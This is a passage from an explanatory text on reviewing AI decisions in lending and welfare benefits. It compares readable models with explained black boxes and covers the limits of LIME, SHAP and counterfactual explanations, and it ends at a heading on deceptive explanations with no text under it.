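Without a flag, the agency's cheapest policy is to review every case, which costs 1,500. The good flag reduces the cost to 1,050, so it is worth 450. The chance-level flag is worth nothing, because the agency would do better to ignore it. If the agency had staff for only 250 reviews, the good flag would be worth 825, since the alternative would be to pick 250 cases at random.

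The flags differ in how many errors they leave unreviewed. Reviewing a wrong output saves 15 on average (75 percent of 20), so a review is worth doing when the chance of error is above one in fifteen. The good flag leaves 20 errors among 750 unflagged outputs, which is under 3 percent. The chance-level flag leaves 75, or 10 percent, so reviewers should have checked those outputs as well. A flag that catches exactly 50 errors costs the same as reviewing everything, so the agency needs one that catches more than 50 among the 250 flagged cases.

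Real flags can be good enough to help. In tests of *Pinocchio* (2026), a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty, reviewing the lowest-scoring half of the outputs caught 83 percent of the errors. If the agency got the same result, its total cost would be about 1,255.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers never overturn a correct output. If they overturned one correct output in twenty, reviewing everything would create 45 new errors and cost 2,400, which is worse than no review. Reviewing only the cases marked by the good flag would cost 1,220.

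The agency can work out the value of an explanation in the same way. Suppose a summary of the evidence raised the correction rate on flagged cases from 75 to 90 percent. The total would fall from 1,050 to 810. But if reading the summary also doubled the cost of each review, the total would be 1,060, slightly worse than without the summary.

Errors also differ in how easily a reviewer can fix them. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank answers for review by multiplying the chance of error by how fixable and how serious the error would be, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone caught almost as many errors as their method. But only about 43 of the errors it caught could be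 corrected using the available evidence, compared with 102 for their method.

Their method left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because those errors were hard to fix. The measure gives no credit for escalating a case, so a benefits agency that adopted it unchanged might correct simple slips and neglect the claimants with the most complicated cases.

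### When nobody knows the price of an error

The example depends heavily on the figure of 20. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave, and on their figures a review costs about 64 percent as much as an undetected error. A benefit claimant can't switch to another provider, so this method would put the cost of a wrongful refusal at almost nothing, even though the claimant may go months without the money, a harm that has no market price.

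A rough estimate of the harm from an error is enough for the agency to choose a policy. With the good flag, reviewing only the flagged cases is best if an error is between about 4 and 50 times as bad as having to do one review. If an error is more than 50 times as bad, the agency should review everything. At twenty minutes each, 50 reviews take about 17 hours. Losing a disability benefit for months is surely worse for a claimant than 17 hours of a caseworker's time is for the agency, so the agency should review every recommended refusal and use the flag only to decide which ones need a longer review. *AllotNet* (2026), a system for allocating humanitarian aid, has a similar rule. It may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

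*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo and colleagues, gives a more general method for cases where people disagree about how serious each kind of error is. The method compares two pieces of information at every probability threshold where a decision-maker might switch from one action to another. If one piece does at least as well at every threshold, it is the better choice regardless of how serious each error is.

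Even if the agency weights errors correctly, the total doesn't show which claimants they affect. The 40 errors that remain under the good flag could all fall on claimants with the same condition, and the total would still be 1,050. The agency therefore needs a separate pass mark for each group it has reason to worry about.

### Reasons owed whatever the outcome

Suppose the agency found that giving reasons for refusals improved no decisions and led to no successful appeals. The reasons would have zero value of information, and omitting them would save time. Would claimants still be entitled to them?

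One reply is that the calculation leaves out some benefits of giving reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) notes that having to state reasons can push decision-makers towards decisions they can justify, and that people who know the reasons can argue against them more effectively. But both are still benefits to outcomes, so the agency could in principle measure them and find neither.

*The Right to Explanation* offers a different basis, informed self-advocacy, which it defines as a person's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. It argues that powerful institutions people can't avoid are legitimate and fair only if people have this ability. It gives the example of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and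 filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and could not have learned from a bare score that anything was wrong.

The paper argues that people need different explanations for different purposes. To contest a decision, they need the rule and the reasons for applying it. To improve their prospects, they need to know what generally causes the result they want, such as what helps people repay loans. The paper also argues that a high-level description of the rules is often enough to hold an institution to account, which keeps the burden of explanation tolerable. For example, an Australian system for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken notices to people with seasonal work. Anyone who knew this method could see the flaw without an explanation of their own case.

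Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, reply that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. They argue that when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, requiring reliable, checkable explanations makes decisions less accurate. This objection is weak for the agency, which set its 50-metre rule in advance, but stronger for the bank, whose model finds its own patterns in past loans. Cordasco and Véliz still accept that institutions sometimes owe people a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

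The agency should therefore keep its requirement to give reasons even if the measured value of those reasons is zero. The letter should pass or fail on whether it is accurate, complete and understandable, not on how many decisions it changes.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) goes further and argues against using AI in ways that largely replace decision-making and leave people to check outputs. It accepts opaque systems in supporting roles, provided that people can still explain the decisions. The agency could follow this advice by having the model find and date every passage about walking without recommending anything. The caseworker would see the September letter beside the March assessment, decide the claim, and write the reasons from their own judgement.

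## Choosing between a model that can be read directly and one explained afterwards

A deployer that needs to know the factors behind each output can get them in two ways, both of which the AI Act allows. It can use a model simple enough for a person to read the factors directly from the calculation. Or it can use a *black box*, a model people can't follow because it is too complicated or secret, together with a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has computed its output.

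### Three kinds of readable model

The simplest kind is a points table. In this invented one for the bank, each point doubles the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment):

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | None: 0; one: 1; two or more: 2 |
| Debt repayments above 40% of income | No: 0; yes: 1 |
| Years in current job | Under two: 1; two to five: 0; over five: −1 |

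| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% |

An applicant with two missed payments, repayments at 45 percent of income and eight years in the job scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The risk is 18 percent, above the bank's 15 percent threshold, so the application goes to a loan officer. If the applicant proves that one missed payment was the bank's mistake, the officer can work out by hand that the total drops to 1 and the risk to 10 percent, which is below the threshold.

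An algorithm can choose the points in the table from past loans. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one called RiskSLIM. It looks for whole-number points that predict well, with a penalty for every input it uses, which keeps the table short.

A short decision tree uses a series of questions instead. The first question in the bank's tree might be whether the applicant missed two or more payments. If so, the next might be whether repayments exceed 40 percent of income. Each path ends with the default rate among past borrowers who gave the same answers, say 22 percent for this applicant. In a tree, debt can therefore raise the estimated risk only for people who have missed payments, which isn't possible in the points table.

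A *generalised additive model* replaces the points with curves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes its output as a sum of smooth functions, one for each input. The bank's curve for years in the job might fall steeply over the first two years and then flatten. To explain a score, the officer reads one value off each curve and adds them up. A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), can also include surfaces that show how two inputs jointly affect the score.

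A model that can be plotted may still be hard to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces EBMs learn are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple bump shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without surfaces.

### Why Rudin rejects explained black boxes

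Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched the model on every input, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation. Any explanation simpler than its model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If a bank's explanation agrees with its model for 90 percent of applicants, the bank misinforms the other 10 percent without knowing which ones they are.

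An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS may have used only those.

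Rudin compares COMPAS with a readable model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1 percent of those items, over half of all forms will contain a mistake.

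People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A loan officer with the points table can see that it leaves out savings and can consider them separately.

The argument about imperfect explanations is weaker than it seems, because a black box can support some explanations that are exactly right. A bank rarely needs one explanation that holds for every input. "With no missed payments, your risk would have been 11 percent" is a claim about one applicant, and the bank can check it by running the model again. Rudin considers such counterfactuals insufficient, partly because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person.

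### Many equally good models

A dataset usually has several models that are about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which at least one of these models must be simple. This partly answers the usual objection to Rudin, that readable models are less accurate.

The proof treats every possible model as a point in a space where models that make similar predictions are close together. The accurate models fill a region of this space. Suppose the simple models are spread widely enough that any ball of a certain size contains at least one. If the accurate region can hold such a ball, at least one accurate model is simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates a case where the region holds four separate balls, so at least four accurate models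 are simple.

According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the data enlarges the set of models that predict about equally well. Loan defaults are noisy because many borrowers default when they later lose a job or fall ill. No application form can reveal this in advance, so a complicated model has little room to improve on a simple one.

The proof holds only under certain conditions, which a bank can't easily verify for its own data. Even if a good readable model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing and expert time. Rudin suggests checking whether very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data. If they do, the bank has good reason to keep looking for a readable model.

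A readable model's explanation is also limited because many other good models could be used for the same decision. The points table gave the applicant 18 percent and the tree gave 22, and the two might be equally accurate overall. The officer can explain exactly how the bank's chosen model reached its figure, but the reasons might have been different with another good model.

### The case for validation instead

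In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London (2019) argues that medicine has never depended on explanation as much as Rudin's position would require. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them seemed sound, and some proved useless or harmful. Careful testing is what protects patients, so London would require developers to show that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular use.

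Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that post-hoc methods can't reliably justify a decision about an individual patient and may give doctors false reassurance. They agree with Rudin about these methods, but instead of her remedy they recommend rigorous validation, including on data from outside the organisation that developed the system.

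The validation view is strongest when the black box is more accurate. Suppose it wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants and the best readable model wrongly refuses 60. A bank that chooses the readable model turns away ten more people per 1,000 who would have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to make up for the refusal. A readable model needs validation just as much, since a points table can be clear and still predict badly.

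Rudin's side has good replies. Validation measures performance across many cases, so the officer cannot learn from it that this applicant's record contains a false missed payment. It can also miss a defect present in both the training and test data. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. Tests at a hospital with different equipment might show a drop in accuracy without revealing its cause.

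The comparison with drugs is also weaker for lending. In a drug trial, researchers follow up both the patients who received the drug and those who did not. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid unless it deliberately lends to some of them. And the US credit rule requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, which a validation report can't supply.

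Neither side shows that the other's safeguard is unnecessary. A deployer should validate whichever model it uses, and a readable model gives it additional ways to find errors and answer complaints. The deployer needs to measure how much accuracy it must give up to get these benefits.

### The cost in accuracy

TabArena is a public benchmark that compares models on 51 tabular datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard, which ranks 99 entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model rated *d* points below another should beat it on a share 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of datasets. A 400-point lead means winning about 91 percent of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026).

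The best EBM entry on the benchmark has a rating of 1,254. LightGBM, which is hard to read because it adds up a large number of small decision trees, has a rating of 1,411. With this gap of 157 points, the EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29 percent of datasets. The gap was 240 points when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark.

But a newer type of model, the *tabular foundation model*, has overtaken both. It is a neural network that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The bank supplies its past loans along with the new application, and the model makes its prediction without further training. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957, so the EBM should beat it on only about 2 percent of datasets.

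Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much, so TabArena also compares each model's error with that of the best model on each dataset. On average, the best model's error is 21 percent lower than the EBM's, 17 percent lower than LightGBM's and 4 percent lower than Kumo-Tabular's. By this measure, the EBM is close to LightGBM and well behind Kumo-Tabular.

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. On six of the datasets, they also removed defaults step by step to see how the models coped when defaults were rare:

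| Model | AUC, 15% default | AUC, 0.25% default | Average error in predicted default rate, all 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 0.783 | 0.718 | 1.42 points too low |
| CatBoost (many trees) | 0.770 | 0.683 | 1.27 points too high |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.08 points too low |

At the 15 percent default rate, TabPFN-3 ranks about 78 in 100 such pairs correctly and logistic regression about 72, a substantial difference for a lender. But logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models, because it fits a straight line to each input where an additive model can fit a curve. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model scored 0.900 and the black box 0.917, a much smaller gap. The paper still favours the black box with post-hoc explanations, which on its datasets lost little of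 what the additive model would have shown.

The last column matters to a bank that uses the score as a probability. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but underpredicted the default rate on every dataset. Baesens and colleagues point out that a bank can correct this by adjusting the scores afterwards.

The choice among readable models often matters less. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the others performed similarly to one another, so a bank loses little by trying a very simple model first. The paper also cites *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. That conclusion is now hard to extend to the best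 foundation models. Foundation models may also help readable models, since GAMformer, a foundation model described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), produces the curves of an additive model.

### Images and free text

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data in which each input has a fixed meaning. "Missed payments" means the same in every row of the bank's table, so it can have its own points. A pixel of an X-ray has no fixed meaning, and neither does "200 metres" in the agency's files, where it might be a measurement, a claimant's estimate or the distance to a bus stop. A points table for pixels or words would be useless or far too long to read.

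For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on.

Developers are now trying something similar for language models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups the designs under five principles, including aligning parts of the model with human concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that uses this approach. Just before the model chooses a token, its calculation passes through a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. The score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and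 a remainder that no concept covers.

In the benefit case, such a model might show that a concept labelled "earlier refusal" had raised the score for "refuse", even though this did not appear in the page of reasoning. But an ordinary neural network still computes how strongly each concept applies to the file. A label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. That is promising, but much stronger models are available, and good general benchmark results don't show that Steerling-8B can decide benefit claims.

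For now, the agency would do better to use a language model only to find the evidence and leave the decision to the caseworker. The extraction remains opaque, but the caseworker can check every extracted fact against the file.

### What financial supervisors might accept

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, considers when supervisors might let banks and insurers use models that fall short of explainability standards. Its proposals do not bind any supervisor.

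Their starting point is that firms should use readable models for critical decisions, or else sufficiently informative explanation techniques. Developers who choose a complex model should have to justify it by comparing it with simpler ones under a variety of conditions. Supervisors could then grant an exception if the complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" and falls only slightly short on explainability, and if the risk of the particular use is acceptable.

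Firms using the exception would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor its outputs. They might also need stricter control of data, more human oversight and automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. Firms would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly where errors could seriously harm them or their customers.

The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because a model that underestimates risk would leave the bank with too little. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of loan or set a higher minimum for the capital figures those models produce.

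Rudin's proposed rule is closer to this than the title of her paper suggests. It would ban a black box only where a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule so that the deployer would have to show that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Both approaches therefore require someone to build a good readable model for comparison. However, the safeguards in the Financial Stability Institute paper mostly protect the bank and its customers as a group. The bank still has a separate duty to tell a refused applicant which factors counted, and none of these safeguards meets it.

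### A rule for choosing

The deployer can apply these conditions in order:

1. If the inputs are text or images, use the model to extract facts that a reviewer can check, and leave the decision to a written rule or a person. If that is impossible, go to condition 4.
2. If the inputs are meaningful values in a table, have the provider build the best readable model and the best black box it can, and test both on the deployer's own recent cases. Before seeing the results, decide how large a difference in the cost of errors would justify a black box. If the difference is smaller, use the readable model.
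3. If the difference is larger, check that the black box is not worse for any group the deployer has reason to worry about. If it is worse for one, use the readable model.
4. Use a black box only if its explanations pass the deployer's tests for every reason it owes to affected people, and only with continuous monitoring and a fallback that staff can switch to the same day.
5. If the black box fails condition 4, use the readable model where it is accurate enough. Otherwise, leave the decision to people.

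## Producing and checking feature attributions and counterfactual explanations

A bank that uses a black-box model needs a separate method to identify the factors behind each output. One option is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in the output, such as six points of risk for missed payments. Another is a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives the output for a changed input, such as the risk the applicant would have had with no missed payments. Standard software produces both, but a loan officer cannot tell a wrong explanation from a right one by looking at it, so the bank has to test the method before relying on it.

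### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black box with a much simpler model that only needs to be accurate for cases similar to the one in question. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe it, the method works on any model, because it only needs the model's outputs. For a loan applicant, the software takes four steps:

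1. It creates a large number of artificial applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's values.
2. It runs the bank's model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial applicants who most resemble the real one.
4. It fits a formula that multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the model's outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

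Σ π(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the bank's model, *x*′ runs over the artificial applicants, π(*x*′) is the weight for similarity, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for using many inputs. The multipliers in *g* are the attributions. If the multiplier for debt repayments is 0.8, each extra percentage point of income spent on debt adds about 0.8 points of risk for applicants like this one.

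LIME uses a rule of thumb to set π, which determines how similar an applicant must be to count as "like this one". If the neighbourhood is too wide, the straight-line formula can miss a sharp bend in the model's response. Some of the artificial applicants will also be impossible, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The bank's model was not trained on any such applicants, so its outputs for them are unreliable.

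### Shapley values: an average over all orders

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is the best-known way of applying them to AI models. If you reveal an applicant's inputs to the model one at a time, each input changes the output by some amount. That amount depends on which inputs the model already has, so the method averages it over every possible order.

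A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the software fills each gap with values from a reference group, such as the bank's past applicants, and averages the resulting outputs.

Suppose a model uses only two inputs, debt and arrears (overdue payments), and predicts a 40 percent risk of default for one applicant. The average prediction is 10 percent with neither input known, 20 percent with only debt known, and 16 percent with only arrears known. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20) and 24 if it comes second (from 16 to 40), so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 17 points. Arrears add 6 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, which averages 13. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the reference group's average.

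The general formula for input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With two inputs, each share is one half. With 20 inputs, the sum has over half a million terms, so software often estimates it from a sample.

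In the same example, debt alone adds 10 points and arrears alone add 6, but together they add 30. The extra 14 points arise only when both are present, and the method gives half of them to each input.

### How the reference group changes the main reason

The bank could instead compare the applicant with approved borrowers who have fairly high debts but rarely miss a payment:

| | Reference: all applicants | Reference: approved borrowers with high debts |
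|---|---|---|
| Neither input known | 10% | 5% |
| Debt alone | 20% | 10% |
| Arrears alone | 16% | 24% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of debt | 17 points | 10.5 points |
| Shapley value of arrears | 13 points | 24.5 points |

The main reason has changed from debt to arrears, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct. Debt best explains how this applicant differs from applicants in general, while arrears best explain how the applicant differs from borrowers who had similar debts and still got loans.

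*Do not explain without context* (2021) used a real credit dataset to compare one applicant with all customers, with those who repaid and with those who defaulted. The importance of each input varied with the comparison group.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records using a known formula for risk, trained a model on them, and compared refused applicants with others who had narrowly passed. When they replaced a broad sample of those who had passed with the ones most similar to each refused applicant, the main reason changed for 32 percent of refusals. Errors in the trained model changed the main reason much less often. With the same comparison group, the trained model and the true formula produced the same main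 reason for 93 percent of applicants.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of the available credit. The overdue account was the main reason when the applicant was compared with the broad sample, which also used 53 percent on average but had fewer overdue accounts. Credit use became the main reason when the applicant was compared with similar applicants, who all had overdue accounts but used only 27 percent of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large.

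US rules largely let the lender choose the comparison group. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, accepts comparisons with either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. A bank could be tempted to choose whichever group produces the less awkward reason.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a refusal notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. This is a good rule, but it does not settle which reference group to use, since both groups that Sudjianto and Burakov compared were close to the threshold. The bank should choose its reference group in advance, record why, and name the group whenever it reports an attribution.

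### Turning attributions into stated reasons

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) describes a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo developed for writing refusal notices. The lender first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that an applicant can understand. It then chooses an approved reference profile, compares the applicant's score with that profile's score, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The factors with the largest contributions become the stated reasons. According to the CFPB commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

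This procedure can leave out the most useful reason. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with only two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

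The bank could rank factors by how much the score falls when it changes each one alone, but this method can fail too. If the same penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors appear harmless. In the four-factor example, the simplest solution is to name all four. With more factors, the bank can compute both rankings and have a person examine any factor near the top of only one.

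### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand automated decisions, contest them, and change future ones. Software finds a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the inputs that moves the output across the decision threshold. For the applicant with a 40 percent risk, the result might be, "If you had no overdue payments and spent 30 percent of your income on debt instead of 45, your estimated risk would be 12 percent."

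The smallest change in the data may be useless to the applicant. A search without restrictions might recommend being eight years older. To avoid this, the bank can set rules for the search:

- Keep fixed what the applicant can't change, and let other inputs change only in a possible direction. Years in the current job can't fall unless the applicant changes jobs.
- Change linked inputs together. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a credit limit, the balance and the percentage used as one block, because changing one alone would create a record that nobody could have.
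- Translate past events into dates. An applicant can't undo a missed payment, but if the model counts only the past two years, the letter can state when the payment will stop counting.
- Offer more than one option, since paying off a debt may be easier for one applicant and waiting six months easier for another.

The applicant also needs to know what else must stay the same. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example of an explanation card for a model trained on German loan data. According to the card, the suggested action remains valid only if the applicant does not open a checking account and their savings stay above 100 Deutschmarks. Few applicants would guess that opening an account could undo their efforts. The paper calls a counterfactual stable if a range of values around it also leads to approval, and proves that a counterfactual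 without such a range gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour.

Even a stable counterfactual shows only how the model's prediction would change. An applicant who clears a bank debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative may lower the predicted risk without becoming more likely to repay. The bank may also retrain its model before the applicant returns, so the letter should either say how long the bank will honour the suggestion or warn that the criteria may change.

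### When different methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the exact position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners shown conflicting explanations either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

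The problem remains in recent credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A letter that gives only four reasons depends on the ranking, so agreement on most of the top ten is not enough.

Some of this conflict is harmless, because LIME estimates how the output responds to small changes in the applicant's data, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's output and a reference group's average among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many known failures to assumptions that users leave unstated, such as the reference used and how a method creates artificial cases. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions, which a bank could require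 its provider to complete.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests of faithfulness can also conflict. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation cites and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. A caseworker would want to know the results of both. Suppose an explanation of the benefit refusal cites only the physiotherapist's March assessment. If the model still recommends refusal when given only that document, the explanation passes the first test. But if the earlier refusal on the cover sheet is also enough to produce a refusal, deleting the assessment changes nothing, and the explanation fails the second test.

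*XALIGN* (2026) suggests showing the results of several explanation methods side by side, and treating agreement as evidence and disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This would help a bank's specialists, but methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree more. A bank that did this could no longer count their agreement as independent evidence.

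### When retraining changes the reasons

Training a model involves random choices, which the software derives from a starting number called a *seed*. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined 77 public datasets and found that SHAP rankings of inputs by overall importance were unstable across seeds in 68 percent of them. The usual cause is correlated inputs. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one version of a model may rely mostly on income and another mostly on the ratio. The paper also proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining, and put every input in order all at once.

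One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report ties between inputs that can't be separated. This produces stable rankings of the inputs, but the averaged reasons accurately describe a bank's decision about an applicant only if the bank also averages the models' predictions, rather than scoring the applicant with one model.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used data on credit card defaults in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks across models, while the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. The third and fourth reasons in a refusal letter may therefore be less stable than the first.

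### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can infer from an attribution. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The first is *completeness*, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. The second is *linearity*, which means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the same attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.

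Because of these properties, an attribution can fail to show how changing an input would change the prediction. If debt is a model's only input, its attribution must equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the reference average. Two models might both predict 40 percent for the applicant and 23 percent on average, so debt gets 17 points in both. Yet a little more debt might raise the applicant's predicted risk in one model and lower it in the other.

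The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose the bank has only the attribution and wants to know which of two ways a model responds when one input changes within a certain range around the applicant's value. Any rule the bank uses will have a lowest chance of being correct among models that respond the first way, and a lowest chance among models that respond the second way. The theorem limits the sum of these two chances to at most 1, which the bank could achieve by tossing a coin.

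The proof assumes that the input varies continuously, that the reference group includes values outside the range, and that the possible models include functions made of straight-line pieces, which neural networks can represent.

The theorem shows that there is no general guarantee that attributions from methods like SHAP reveal how a model would respond to a change in an input. It does not cover models restricted to linear formulas, for which most methods give the right answer. For other models, an attribution can still point in the right direction, and it can still correctly divide up the difference from the reference group. A bank can therefore use SHAP to identify which factors separated an applicant from approved borrowers, but it needs further evidence to turn "debt contributed 17 points" into "reduce your debt".

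Bilodeau and colleagues also tested, using neural networks on eight datasets, whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to an input at all and if raising that input slightly would raise the output. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) described models in which SHAP assigns zero to the only relevant input, so a zero does not prove that the model ignored that input.

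As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the inputs and running the model again, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90 percent of cases in which a model was sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms. That is a manageable number for most tabular models.

### Explanations designed to deceive

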